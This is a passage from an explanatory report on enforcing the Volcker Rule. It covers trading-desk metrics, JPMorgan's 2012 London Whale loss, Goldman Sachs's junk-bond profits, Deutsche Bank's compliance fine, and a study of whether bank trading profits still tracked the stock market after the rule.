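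The metrics record what a desk holds, earns and trades, but desks A and B differ in how they would have responded to a bid that no customer made. Desk B would have refused a bid of 98.5 on the tenth day. To detect that, a supervisor needs to know what prices the desks quoted. Desk A wanted a buyer, so it would have offered the bonds close to the market price throughout the forty days. Desk B would have asked for much more, or told customers that it had none to sell. A log of quotes and enquiries could therefore distinguish the two desks.

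The supervisor could also compare the purchase with past customer demand. If customers usually buy $40 million of similar bonds a week, the desk has bought two and a half weeks' supply. If they buy $2 million a week, it has bought almost a year's supply and will find it hard to justify the bonds as inventory. This comparison would expose desk B only if it had bought more than customers were likely to want.

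A hedge is limited evidence of a trader's purpose. Treasury futures, like bonds, lose value when interest rates rise, so a trader who has sold them gains. A market maker holding bonds until a buyer appears may sell some of these futures to bring the desk's sensitivity to rates close to zero. But a trader who thinks one company's bond is unusually cheap may do the same, because a general rise in rates could cause a loss even if the trader is right about the bond.

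Repetition helps much more. Suppose each desk takes two hundred such positions in a year, and for half of them a customer makes a reasonable bid within ten days. Desk A will sell about a hundred within ten days. Desk B will accept a bid only if the price has risen as far as it hoped, so more of its positions will grow old. The desks' aging schedules, which were identical for a single position, will diverge. A patient supervisor can therefore learn something from the metrics even about desk B, provided that the desk bets often and customers give it chances to sell.

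### A desk that stands out

Desk C, also invented, is an easier case. The next table compares its readings over sixty days with those of an ordinary market maker in similar bonds. For simplicity, each desk ends the period with as much inventory as it started with.

| Metric | Ordinary market maker | Desk C |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and limit | $60 million of $75 million | $300 million of $320 million |
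| Limit usage | 80% | 94% |
| Loss if yields rise by 0.01 percentage points | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| VaR and stressed VaR | $0.6 million and $1.7 million | $2.8 million and $8.4 million |
| Total profit | $2 million | $9 million |
| Share of profit from the day's trades | 80% | 1% |
| Trades with customers | $660 million | $10 million |
| Trades with non-customers | $60 million | $20 million |
| Turnover | 12 | 0.1 |
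| Inventory held for sixty days or more | 5% | 95% |
| Customer-facing trade ratio, by value | 11 | 0.5 |

Desk C holds a large inventory, hardly trades, deals mostly with non-customers and makes almost all its money from price changes. Only its limit usage looks normal, because the bank set its limit more than four times as high as the other desk's. The bank would have to justify that limit with a study of customer demand, but customers traded only $10 million with the desk in sixty days.

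If readings like these were a hundred times as common on desks that bet as on desks that make markets, prior odds of 1 to 19 that a desk is betting would become 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%. The supervisor should estimate that ratio for all the readings together, because a large inventory raises both VaR and the sensitivities.

Desk C might still be an innocent market maker whose customers sold it many bonds and then stopped trading after a scare. If so, its reports from the previous quarter should show heavy buying from customers. But a $9 million gain would be a little surprising in such a market.

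These two desks also show why the agencies insisted on small units. If one bank owned both and reported them as a single unit, their combined turnover would be 2.1 and their customer ratio 8.4, and neither figure would draw much attention to desk C.

### Defects in the reported figures

In 2019 the CFTC and the four other agencies that enforce the rule published a revised version. Banks had been filing reports for five years by then, and the accompanying release describes several problems with those reports.

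The customer-facing trade ratio divides a desk's trades with customers by its trades with everyone else. A desk that trades only with customers therefore has no figure to report, because the calculation would divide by zero. The ratio also exaggerates small differences between desks that trade almost entirely with customers. A desk that makes 99 of its 100 trades with customers scores 99, while one that makes 98 of them with customers scores 49. Dividing customer trades by all trades would have avoided both problems, giving these three desks 100%, 99% and 98%.

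Internal trades caused more confusion. Desks in the same banking group often trade with each other, for example to pass a risk to the desk best able to manage it, or because one desk has better access to a market. The agencies found that banks sometimes reported these as trades with customers, sometimes as trades with non-customers, and sometimes not at all. Suppose a desk does $100 million of trades with customers, $20 million with outside non-customers and $60 million with other desks in its own bank:

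- If the bank counts the internal trades as customer trades, the ratio is 160 to 20, or 8.
- If it counts them as non-customer trades, the ratio is 100 to 80, or 1.25.
- If it leaves them out, the ratio is 100 to 20, or 5.

A supervisor comparing banks could easily have mistaken a difference in bookkeeping for a difference in conduct. Leaving out internal trades also makes it harder to follow a desk's positions. Bonds that arrive from another desk appear in the inventory and risk figures without a reported trade showing where they came from.

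The agencies concluded that for derivatives, inventory aging did not appear to be a meaningful sign of prohibited trading or excessive risk. This is unsurprising given how dealers manage derivatives. To remove the risk in a ten-year interest rate swap, a dealer will often enter a second swap that cancels out the first. Both contracts may then stay on the books for ten years, though the dealer has had almost no risk since the first day. A speculator, by contrast, can keep a bet open for years using three-month contracts, replacing each one when it expires, so that no contract is ever more than three months old.

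The agencies found the 30-, 60- and 90-day inventory turnover figures more complicated and less effective than the daily positions from which banks calculated them. The formula can also mislead. A desk that starts the month with $5 million of bonds, buys another $100 million and sells nothing has a turnover of 20, which suggests frequent buying and selling. Daily positions would immediately show that the desk was accumulating bonds.

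Banks also sent in a great deal of data that regulators could do without. When several desks shared a limit, the bank reported it again for each of them every day. The agencies expected that ending the daily reports of sensitivities would by itself cut the volume of data by more than half. Goldman Sachs argued that stressed VaR had only an "attenuated relationship" to proprietary trading, and desks did not typically use it to control their risks anyway. SIFMA added that banks broke down their profits by risk factor in more or less detail, which made it hard to compare one bank with another. These were partly complaints from an industry that wanted less paperwork, but the agencies' own account of internal trades shows that comparisons between banks were unreliable. (The agencies dropped or replaced several of the metrics as a result.)

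### A reason to look more closely

Appendix A states that the metrics are "not intended to serve as a dispositive tool" for identifying permitted or prohibited activity, meaning they are not meant to settle the question by themselves. In 2011 the agencies had already said that no metric or combination of metrics could accurately identify proprietary trading unless someone also examined the facts and context. Banks had developed many of these measurements to manage risk, and nobody had previously used them to work out why a trader had taken a position.

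The agencies wanted to use the metrics to monitor patterns, find activity that needed further review and decide how often to examine each desk. The bank usually did the first review. Under Appendix B of the 2013 rule, a large bank had to set its own numerical thresholds for each desk and look more closely at any activity inconsistent with them. If the metrics and the surrounding facts suggested a reasonable likelihood of a violation, the bank had to investigate immediately, inform senior management and the regulator, and correct the problem, for instance by selling the position or disciplining the trader.

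To illustrate the distinction with invented numbers, suppose that 8 of 400 desks are betting heavily, and that the metrics flag 6 of those 8 along with 5% of the other 392. About 26 desks would be flagged, and only 6 of them (23%) would be betting heavily. Punishing all 26 would be indefensible, but reviewing 26 desks is far less work than reviewing 400. The metrics would also miss two desks that resemble desk B, so a supervisor should not treat ordinary readings as proof of compliance.

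The principle left banks and the public unsure what counted as prohibited trading. Americans for Financial Reform (2015) complained that, two years after adopting the rule, the agencies had still not said how they would use the metrics, what readings would indicate proprietary trading or how they would penalise it. Some banks had proposed that regulators presume a desk compliant while it stayed within agreed numerical thresholds. The agencies replied that nobody had supplied the data to support particular thresholds. A turnover that is normal for one kind of instrument may be alarming for another, and a fixed threshold could restrict legitimate trading when market conditions changed.

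It made some sense for regulators not to publish thresholds, because a trader who knows the official threshold can stay just inside it. But this gave only partial protection, because each bank had chosen the thresholds that would trigger its own reviews and so knew what they were. Oliver Wyman had warned that banks might avoid legitimate business that would make their metrics look worse, and a bank may do so even if the only penalty is a tiresome review.

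## JPMorgan's 2012 loss on trades described as hedges

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on trades that it described as hedges. The Volcker Rule did not yet apply, so the case can't show how well the rule works. But the bank's managers were already watching several of the figures that regulators later collected as metrics, including limit usage, sensitivities and VaR. Two long investigations recorded how the bank handled those figures once they became inconvenient.

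A task force of JPMorgan managers published the first report in January 2013. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the second, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, that March. The subcommittee's chairman, Carl Levin, had co-written section 619 and had an obvious interest in showing that banks disguise bets as hedges. However, the subcommittee's Democratic and Republican staff issued the report jointly, and most of the report's evidence comes from the bank's own e-mails, spreadsheets and recorded phone calls.

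### How the portfolio grew

The trades belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. From about 2007 the CIO built up a set of credit default swaps, which work like insurance on debt. The buyer pays a regular premium and receives a payout if the borrower defaults, so the contract gains value when default looks more likely. The bank called these holdings the Synthetic Credit Portfolio and intended them to make money in a credit crisis, when its loans and bonds would be losing money.

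During 2011 the portfolio's net size, measured by the amount of debt insured, rose from $4 billion to $51 billion. That autumn the CIO made about $400 million on contracts that paid out when American Airlines went bankrupt. Senior managers then asked the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the total regulators use to calculate how much capital a bank needs. The obvious way was to close positions, but the traders estimated that closing about a third of the portfolio would cost just over $500 million.

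They decided to keep most of the insurance they had bought and to sell insurance on other, mostly safer companies. The two positions were supposed to offset each other, and the premiums from the insurance they sold would help pay for the insurance they had bought. By the end of March 2012, the portfolio's net size had tripled to $157 billion, and the CIO had sold so much insurance that the portfolio would lose money overall if credit conditions worsened. Other traders noticed the huge orders and nicknamed Bruno Iksil, who placed many of them, the London Whale.

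The bank originally recorded losses on the portfolio of about $100 million for January, $69 million for February and $550 million for March. In July it added $660 million to the first-quarter loss because it no longer trusted the traders' valuations. The portfolio lost another $4.4 billion in the second quarter.

### A new model halves the measured risk

In mid-January the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million, and its trades pushed the whole bank over a limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. The request he approved stated that the CIO would soon have an improved VaR model.

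The bank switched to that model at the end of the month. The CIO's VaR for 27 January was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. The change reduced usage of the ordinary $95 million limit from 139% to 69% without any sale of positions.

There were respectable reasons for wanting a new model. The CIO's staff thought the old one overstated the portfolio's risk, and they had begun work on a replacement in 2011, before the breach. But the man who built it had never built a VaR model before, and it ran on a series of spreadsheets between which staff copied and pasted data by hand. The task force later found a mistake in one of the formulas. To measure how much a default rate $h$ had changed from one day to the next, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the two rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

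$$\text{intended: }\frac{h_1-h_0}{(h_1+h_0)/2}\qquad\text{actual: }\frac{h_1-h_0}{h_1+h_0}$$

If the rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%, the intended formula would give a change of 9.5%, while the formula actually used would give 4.8%. The task force thought the mistake probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered VaR. The mistake may not account for the whole drop in VaR, since the old and new models also differed by design.

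Neither investigation showed that anyone had introduced the mistake on purpose. The task force found that the CIO had pressed for quick approval of the new model because it was over its limit, and that the bank's model reviewers may have overlooked flaws as a result. Almost everyone involved liked the model's lower VaR, so they had less reason to look for errors. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

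The bank had told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, that the new model would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%. The OCC did not question this at the time. It could easily have asked the bank to keep running the old model alongside the new one for a few months, which would have shown the gap between them every day.

### Breached limits and a dismissed warning

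The CIO had other risk limits besides VaR, and the subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of its limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. The portfolio's sensitivity to a small change in credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, was double its limit in January and more than eleven times its limit by mid-April. The CIO's risk managers considered this measure a poor fit for the portfolio because it added up sensitivities to very different kinds of debt, and they planned to replace the limit. They may have been right, but they let the traders keep buying while they worked on a better measure.

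Another figure, the comprehensive risk measure, estimates the one-year loss that a portfolio of credit derivatives should exceed only once in a thousand years. It rose from about $2 billion at the start of January to $6.3 billion around the end of February. The CIO's chief risk officer for markets wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage". The final loss was very close to $6.3 billion, though this was partly luck, since the measure describes an extreme case and is not a forecast.

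Each dismissal had a technical argument, and some of those arguments were reasonable. But three of the measures (the old VaR, the spread sensitivity and the comprehensive risk measure) rose sharply over the same weeks, while the measure that fell was the one the CIO had just rebuilt. Although the three that rose all depended on the size of the same positions, it is hard to believe that they had all become wrong at once.

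Some of this information reached the OCC too. The subcommittee found that the bank's routine reports disclosed breaches, which examiners did not follow up, but that the bank had left out or delayed other data about the CIO.

### Favourable prices

The credit default swaps did not trade on an exchange with an official closing price, so the CIO's traders marked (valued) them each day by choosing a price between what dealers would pay and what they would charge. Until January the traders had generally chosen a price near the midpoint. As losses grew, they chose prices closer to whichever end of the range made the portfolio look better.

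For several days in March, a junior trader kept a spreadsheet of the difference between the portfolio's reported losses and its losses at midpoint prices. By 16 March the reported loss for the year was $161 million. At midpoint prices it would have been $593 million, so the choice of price concealed $432 million. That was less than 0.3% of the $157 billion of debt the portfolio insured at the end of the month. In a portfolio this large, prices that each look defensible can add up to a very misleading total.

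On a recorded call that day, Iksil complained to the junior trader that the gap their boss wanted was "getting idiotic". The call and the spreadsheet are strong evidence that the traders knew the reported loss was too low. On 10 April the CIO estimated the day's loss at $6 million, then raised the estimate to roughly $400 million about ninety minutes later.

The group at the bank that checked the traders' prices was understaffed and accepted any price within a tolerance of outside quotes. Evidence from people the traders didn't control was more useful. JPMorgan's investment bank held some of the same derivatives and valued them differently. The CIO's trading partners, who had to exchange collateral based on the contracts' value, disputed its prices by as much as $690 million in total. A supervisor could have learned a lot from those disputes without understanding the VaR model.

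The traders had some influence even over market prices. On 29 February, the CIO sold an enormous amount of insurance on one credit index. The price of that insurance helped determine the portfolio's month-end value, and the CFTC later found that the traders had recklessly disregarded the effect of their sales on it. JPMorgan paid $100 million to settle the case.

### What the trades were hedging

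When the subcommittee asked what the portfolio was hedging, JPMorgan said at different times that it protected the CIO's own investments, the bank's loans, or the whole bank against a severe economic downturn. The subcommittee could not find a document that identified the assets being hedged, showed how large the hedge should be, or recorded a test of whether it worked. The CIO did keep such records for its hedges of interest rates and the mortgage business.

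Any of the three answers might have been honest in 2007, because a portfolio that gains when borrowers default protects a lender. None of them explains the trades of early 2012, which reversed the portfolio's position so that it would lose money in a downturn, as the loans would. On 13 April the bank's finance chief nevertheless told investors that the positions were hedges and he expected the final Volcker Rule to allow them. Dimon called the press coverage "a complete tempest in a teapot". In June, he told senators that the portfolio had turned into something he could not defend.

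The trades had changed but were still described as hedges. This is close to relabelling, except that nobody needed to invent a label. Managers who had approved a hedge years earlier could go on believing the trades were a hedge because no document required them to check.

### The bank's account and the subcommittee's

JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (July 2012) attributed the loss to poor judgment, execution and escalation in the CIO, and to scrutiny that had not kept pace with the portfolio. The full report of January 2013 added that the CIO's risk managers were too weak, its risk limits too coarse and the approval of the VaR model inadequate. The bank acknowledged that some traders might have tried to hide the full loss. By its account, a sensible hedge had gone wrong and superiors had trusted those traders for too long.

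The subcommittee concluded that the portfolio had become a high-risk proprietary bet, and that the bank had misinformed investors, regulators and the public about it. JPMorgan admitted serious mistakes but denied that its senior managers had meant to mislead anyone. The two sides largely agreed on the events in the CIO but disagreed about how much the executives above it understood in April, when losses were growing and the bank's public statements were still calm.

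The bank's review has an obvious weakness on that point, because the task force that wrote it worked for Dimon. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, highlighted the task force's description of its views on Dimon as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". According to ABF Journal (2013), the bank said in a statement that Dimon bore "ultimate responsibility" for the failures, and praised him for responding "forcefully" once he understood them. The board halved his pay for 2012, to $11.5 million. Still, the task force disclosed the spreadsheet error and the pressure on the model reviewers, both of which made the bank look bad.

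On 14 January 2013 the Federal Reserve and the OCC ordered JPMorgan Chase to repair its controls. The bank told investors that many of the required actions matched its own reviewers' recommendations. In September it agreed to pay $920 million to three US agencies and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, and in October it agreed to pay the CFTC $100 million.

American prosecutors charged two of the traders, Javier Martin-Artajo and Julien Grout, with hiding losses. Iksil agreed to testify against them. The prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017 because they no longer believed they could rely on his testimony, and no court decided whether the two men had committed a crime. The case for deliberate manipulation is strong for the prices but weak for the VaR model. Describing the trades as hedges seems at least as likely to have been self-deception as deceit.

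### The 2013 hedging exemption

Section 619 already allowed only hedges designed to reduce "specific risks" from a bank's positions, singly or in aggregate. The agencies' 2011 proposal required, among other conditions, that a hedge be reasonably correlated with the risk. Critics feared that a bank could justify almost any trade as a hedge of its business in general. The agencies had JPMorgan's loss to consider by the time they finished the rule in December 2013. Jack Lew, the Treasury Secretary, said the rule would prohibit bets like the London Whale trades that were "masked as risk-mitigating hedges".

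The final exemption required that a hedge, when made, demonstrably reduce or significantly mitigate one or more "specific, identifiable risks" from identified positions. The hedge could not create a significant new risk unless the bank hedged that too, and the bank had to keep monitoring the hedge and adjust it as the positions changed. The bank could still hedge the combined risk of many positions. But the agencies explained that the exemption did not cover trades meant to profit from a general downturn or to offset falling revenue, which rules out at least the broadest of JPMorgan's explanations.

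The bank also had to carry out a correlation analysis, to test whether the hedge tends to gain when the hedged positions lose. Suppose a bank's loans have a daily standard deviation of $\sigma_L$, the hedge has one of $s$, and $\rho$ measures how closely the hedge moves in the opposite direction. The standard deviation of the two together is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\sigma_L^2+s^2-2\rho\,\sigma_L s}$$

The table uses invented figures, with $\sigma_L$ at $10 million and a correlation of 0.8 in strength throughout.

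| Hedge | Standard deviation of the hedge | Loans and hedge together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $10 million |
| Best size | $8 million | $6 million |
| Twice the best size | $16 million | $10 million |
| Nearly four times the best size | $30 million | $22.8 million |
| Best size, wrong direction | $8 million | $17.1 million |

The third and fourth hedges are as well correlated with the loans as the second, yet one doesn't reduce the risk and the other more than doubles it. A bank could therefore pass a correlation test with a hedge that is far too big, which is why the requirement that a hedge demonstrably reduce risk matters. The last row roughly describes what JPMorgan had done by March 2012.

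For some hedges, the bank also had to record, at the time of the trade, the risk, the strategy for reducing it and the desk responsible. This applied when one desk hedged another's positions, when a hedge covered several desks, or when a desk used an instrument that its written policies did not list. In such cases, which included the CIO's trades, nobody can see the hedge and the hedged position side by side. With a record like this, a supervisor could have compared the CIO's later explanation with its first, though the record would not have stopped the CIO from changing its explanation.

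The London Whale portfolio as it stood in 2012 would have failed the hedging exemption's formal requirements, since the bank had not identified what it was hedging. A bank that knew the rule would have prepared better. Credit indices move with most corporate debt, so the CIO could have named some loans and shown a reasonable correlation. The size and direction of the hedge would have been harder to justify, but the calculation would have used the bank's own models and prices, which were the problem in 2012. The 2013 rule did require independent testing of the analysis. In 2019, after banks complained of the cost and delay, the agencies dropped the specific requirement for correlation analysis and the word "demonstrably", though large trading banks still had to analyse and independently test their hedges.

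## The Goldman Sachs bond profit and the Deutsche Bank fine

The Volcker Rule's ban on proprietary trading took effect in July 2015. Within a year a trader at Goldman Sachs had made more than $100 million by buying bonds cheaply and selling them after their prices rose, and no regulator announced any action. In April 2017 the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche Bank under the rule without accusing anyone there of a prohibited trade.

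### Buying junk bonds in a sell-off

Companies with weak credit ratings issue high-yield bonds, also called junk bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is more likely to default. Prices of these bonds fell sharply from mid-December 2015, as fears about energy companies extended to the wider economy. Investors pulled money out of high-yield funds, and the fund managers had to sell bonds.

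Thomas Malafronte, who traded these bonds for Goldman in New York, began buying in January. Business Insider's *A 34-year old trader at Goldman Sachs made a $100 million profit* (2016), which drew on a story in The Wall Street Journal, says he bought billions of dollars of bonds from clients anxious to sell. He resold some within a day and held others for weeks. On some days he accounted for more than a third of trading in certain bonds. The Journal put his profit at over $100 million by the end of June, and BusinessLIVE's *Distressed debts hit Goldman Sachs* (2017) put it at about $250 million by the end of September.

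All of this could be market making. Customers needed to sell quickly when few others wanted to buy, and Goldman bought the bonds at the risk that prices would fall further. Holding bonds for days or weeks was not unusual. Business Insider cites Barclays research which found that 36% of bond trades of $1 million or more in 2015 had no offsetting trade within five days.

Even the size of the profit could be an innocent reward for buying from investors who needed to sell quickly. The press did not report exactly how much Malafronte bought, but if it was $4 billion, a profit of $100 million is 2.5%. That is modest compared with the price drop in Duffie's example, where shares that index funds had to sell at once fell by more than a tenth before they recovered.

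The same facts also fit a bet in which Malafronte thought the bonds were too cheap, bought as many as he could and waited. The Bloomberg Gadfly column *Goldman Sachs's Debt-Trading Miss Makes Case for Volcker Rule* (2017) asked how he could have earned so much without taking substantial risk. *Bring back the prop traders!* (eFinancialCareers, 2016) repeated a former boss's description of him as a "tremendous risk taker". Neither point does much to distinguish a bet from market making, because a market maker who buys in a falling market also takes substantial risk.

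The quantity he bought is more suggestive. Business Insider quotes a June 2016 estimate by Deutsche Bank analysts that dealers as a group held an average of barely $1 billion in high-yield inventory. A trader who bought billions must have either resold most of the bonds quickly or held far more than dealers usually did.

The test of expected customer demand (RENTD) required Goldman to reasonably expect that customers would soon want to buy the bonds, not just that they wanted to sell them. In January 2016, customers were leaving the market. Goldman could have argued that they would return once prices settled, but that is almost the same as forecasting that prices would rise. Goldman probably met the test easily for the bonds Malafronte resold within a day. Whether it met the test for those he held for weeks depends on what the bank had written down about future demand when he bought them.

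It would also help to know who started each trade. If clients called Malafronte for a price, he was providing the service that the exemption protects, but if he called the holders and offered to buy, he looks more like an investor. His share of the trading is consistent with both, since he may have been accumulating bonds or may have been the only dealer still responding to clients. The customer-facing trade ratio would not have settled this, because it counted sellers as customers whether they called him or he called them.

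BusinessLIVE, republishing a Bloomberg story, reported that Goldman's executives had examined the trades and judged that they complied with the Volcker Rule. Goldman had profited from the trades, and outsiders could not check its judgment. If the purchases took the desk over its limits, the paperwork for raising those limits would be the best evidence of what the bank expected at the time.

As of October 2018, Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund knew of no enforcement action over the trades (*The Volcker Rule*, 2018). Bloomberg Law's *Goldman’s Leveraged Finance Trading Head Malafronte to Exit Firm* (2023) reports that Goldman put Malafronte in charge of its US leveraged finance trading in 2019 and that his 2016 trading revenue was about $300 million. Bank examinations are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether examiners reviewed the trades and were satisfied or never looked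 into them.

### When the bets lose money

Losses attracted the same suspicion. In early 2017 another Goldman desk, which traded the debt of companies in or near bankruptcy, lost tens of millions of dollars on a few borrowers. BusinessLIVE reported that the bank had held roughly $200 million of bonds in the coal company Peabody Energy, about ten times as much as other major dealers. A holding so much larger than competitors' is a reason to ask about customer demand. Goldman had unusually many hedge fund clients, who may have wanted more of this debt than other banks' customers did. Its spokesman said that other factors were the main causes of the bank's weak quarter, and that the desk had done better than a year before.

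Macaskill (2017), in *Macaskill on markets*, compared Goldman with Morgan Stanley, which earned more from trading that quarter despite a lower average VaR ($44 million against Goldman's $64 million). He took this as a sign that Goldman had chosen to take more risk and that the choice had backfired. The choice probably had backfired, but firm-wide VaR can't show whether the risk came from serving customers.

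A year earlier, Credit Suisse had written down more than $600 million of distressed debt and securitisations. In May 2016, Senator Jeff Merkley wrote to five regulators to ask whether the losses might point to a violation (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley Prods Regulators on Credit Suisse Losses*). Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund knew of no action in that case either.

The legality of a position doesn't depend on whether it made or lost money. Desk B would have been betting regardless of whether its bonds rose or fell. But outsiders see little of a bank's trading apart from unusual gains and losses, so they argue about those.

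### What Deutsche Bank had failed to do

The 2013 rule required the chief executive of a large bank to attest in writing every year that the bank had a working compliance programme. On 30 March 2016 Deutsche Bank's co-chief executive sent the Federal Reserve an attestation that disclosed weaknesses in the programme's governance, design and operation. The Federal Reserve (2017) announced its order on 20 April 2017, with a penalty of $19.7 million. The law firm Kramer Levin's client note, *Federal Reserve Finds First Bank in Violation of the Volcker Rule*, calls this the first violation of the rule that the Fed had found.

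Katz and Forster (2017), in *Federal Reserve Board Obtains First Volcker Rule Consent Order*, summarise what the Fed found:

- The bank had significant gaps in its policies, management framework and internal controls, and these limited the scope of its independent testing.
- It had significant weaknesses in its demonstrable analyses of customer demand. Its control staff had also not sufficiently reviewed or challenged the methods by which desks estimated RENTD.
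- It had weaknesses in how it reported and monitored its metrics. Together with the poor controls, they limited its ability to detect prohibited trades.

The second finding concerns a central part of the market-making exemption. As the earlier example of a corporate bond desk showed, the same customer history can support very different inventory limits, so someone outside the desk has to ask why it chose a particular limit. Nobody at Deutsche Bank questioned these choices firmly enough, and because the bank monitored its metrics weakly, anyone there was less likely to notice the consequences.

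However, poor analysis is weak evidence of betting. Kramer Levin points out that most banks had never collected the data needed to estimate RENTD. The data could be spread over several trading systems, and banks had to separate past customer trades from the rest. An honest desk could easily have done the analysis badly in the first year.

The order gave the bank sixty days to submit plans for better oversight and controls. Kramer Levin lists their contents, including written policies defining what each desk could trade, surveillance to detect potential violations, and more detailed metrics. Once the Fed approved the plans, the bank had six months to carry them out. The Federal Reserve (2020) ended one of its orders of that date against Deutsche Bank in February 2020, and Reg Report's *Fed terminates previous actions against Discover, JPMorgan Chase, Deutsche Bank AG, RBS* (2020) identified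 it as the Volcker order.

### Why the Fed fined the process

Hamilton, in *Deutsche Bank Is First Bank Busted for Breaking Volcker Rule*, noted that the Fed did not accuse the bank of making banned proprietary trades. Euromoney's *Regulation*, an opinion piece, argues that the ban depends on what traders intend, which is hard to prove afterwards, so the Fed targeted the procedures meant to keep traders within the rule. An examiner can establish from a bank's files that a study is inadequate or that nobody reviewed it, and Deutsche Bank had already admitted to many such failings.

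The missing analysis also made the trades themselves harder to judge. A supervisor needs a sound estimate of expected customer demand to show that a desk's inventory exceeded it, and Deutsche Bank's estimates were unsound. The Fed could have made its own estimates, but only from the bank's incomplete data.

On a strict reading of the rule, a desk without an adequate demonstrable analysis arguably had no market-making exemption, so the ban would have covered its trading whatever the traders intended. The Fed did not apply the rule this strictly. Doing so would have treated a great deal of ordinary market making as a violation because of poor paperwork, at a bank that had reported the problem itself.

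Fining banks for poor compliance processes gives them a reason to produce the evidence that a later investigation would need. But it can also punish the wrong bank. Macaskill contrasted Goldman, which seemed to interpret the rule generously in its own favour, with Deutsche Bank, which had not put proper instructions in place. If regulators penalise only poor documentation, a bank whose traders take bold positions but document them well is less likely to be fined than a cautious bank with poor records.

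The $19.7 million fine was about a fifth of what Malafronte reportedly made in six months. On the same day, the Fed also fined Deutsche Bank $136.9 million for failing to notice that its currency traders were discussing their positions with competitors in chatrooms. The smaller fine would not have done much to deter a bank choosing between thorough compliance and profitable trading, though the bank would also have had to consider the burden of closer supervision.

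The Fed also fined a bank that had disclosed its own weaknesses, which might encourage other chief executives to write blander attestations. Euromoney wrote that the admission was probably one reason the penalty was so small, and Hamilton reported that the Fed gave the bank credit for starting to fix the weaknesses. Such a discount preserves some of the incentive to be candid, provided that banks believe they would have paid much more if they had stayed silent.

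### Why there were so few findings

Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund counted the Deutsche Bank fine as the only penalty imposed under the rule by October 2018, more than three years after the ban took effect. No regulator appears to have publicly found prohibited proprietary trading on the merits between then and December 2026. Regulators may have dealt with some violations privately, for instance by telling a bank to sell a position.

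One explanation is that the rule deterred banks from betting. The other is that some went on betting and nobody could prove it. Suppose that $V$ desks break the ban and that regulators have a chance $p$ of proving it at any one of them, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{no findings})=(1-p)^V$$

If two desks break the ban and the chance of proving each violation is 50%, the probability of no findings is 25%. If a hundred desks break it and the chance is 1%, the probability is about 37%. An empty record is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with a hundred violators as with two, so it is very weak evidence about which explanation is right.

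Large banks closed their openly proprietary desks before the agencies had finished the rule, and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, a severe critic of the regulators, accepts that many proprietary traders reportedly left for hedge funds and similar firms. Deterrence, or at least compliance, probably explains why examiners did not find desks that existed purely to bet. It does less to explain the lack of findings about market-making desks, where some of those traders had moved and where the metrics can look the same whether a trader is making markets or betting.

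Proof was difficult but possible. Examiners can ask for messages and records of quotes, and that sort of evidence exposed what JPMorgan's traders were doing in 2012. Section 619 also does not require certainty. An agency must order a bank to stop an activity, after notice and a hearing, if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the activity violates the ban. Another possibility, then, is that regulators did not try very hard. Senator Jeff Merkley suspected this, and in a later letter published by his office he told the agencies that the evidence of non-compliance was "not conclusive" but should have prompted them to "dig deeper".

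The agencies could narrow this down by publishing how many desks they had investigated and why they closed each case. Deterrence would be more likely if they rarely found anything suspicious, and the second explanation would be more likely if they often suspected a bet but dropped the case for lack of evidence. In 2015, Americans for Financial Reform asked for figures showing the rule's effect on banks' activities or risks. These would also help, although other regulations and market conditions changed how much banks traded too.

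Better still, examiners could choose desks at random and study all their messages, customer enquiries and refused bids. The desks that metrics flag are a poor sample because they leave out traders who bet discreetly. A random sample would give an estimate of $V$ that doesn't depend on the metrics, at least for bets that leave a trace in a desk's records.

To estimate $p$, the agencies could test their examiners on old cases. They could give examiners a mix of anonymized metrics and trading records from ordinary market makers and the openly proprietary desks that GAO studied, then ask them to identify the proprietary desks. If examiners failed, the lack of findings since 2015 would provide no reassurance. Success would be somewhat reassuring, but the test would be easier than the real task because those desks had no reason to disguise their trading.

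## What bank trading data showed after the rule

The lack of enforcement findings is consistent with a rule that deterred betting, but almost as consistent with a rule that nobody could enforce. Banks' profits provide other evidence, because a bank whose traders bet on rising share prices makes money in weeks when the stock market rises and loses money when it falls. If the rule stopped such bets, that pattern should have faded after 2014. Three economists at the Federal Reserve checked whether it did, and other researchers measured what the rule cost investors who needed a bank to buy their bonds.

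### How closely profits followed the stock market

*Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2021) studied the daily trading profits of 13 banks that held about 90% of the US banking sector's trading assets. The banks had reported these figures to the Fed since January 2013 under separate capital rules, so the data begin before the Volcker Rule formally took effect in April 2014, and banks had until July 2015 to comply in full. The figures cover only gains and losses on positions a bank already held at the end of the previous day. Because they leave out fees and commissions, they are well suited to finding bets on prices.

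The economists added up each bank's profits by week and divided them by its VaR, so that large and small banks could be compared. They then estimated how far the result moved with seven market factors, including share prices, interest rates, credit spreads and the dollar. In simplified form:

$$\frac{\text{profit}_{it}}{\text{VaR}_{it}}=\lambda_i+\alpha I_t+\beta M_t+\gamma I_tM_t+\text{other factors}+\varepsilon_{it}$$

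Here $i$ is the bank, $t$ is the week and $\lambda_i$ allows for differences in banks' average profits. $M_t$ is the stock market's return, and $I_t$ is 0 before April 2014 and 1 afterwards. The sensitivity of profits to the stock market is therefore $\beta$ before the rule and $\beta+\gamma$ after it.

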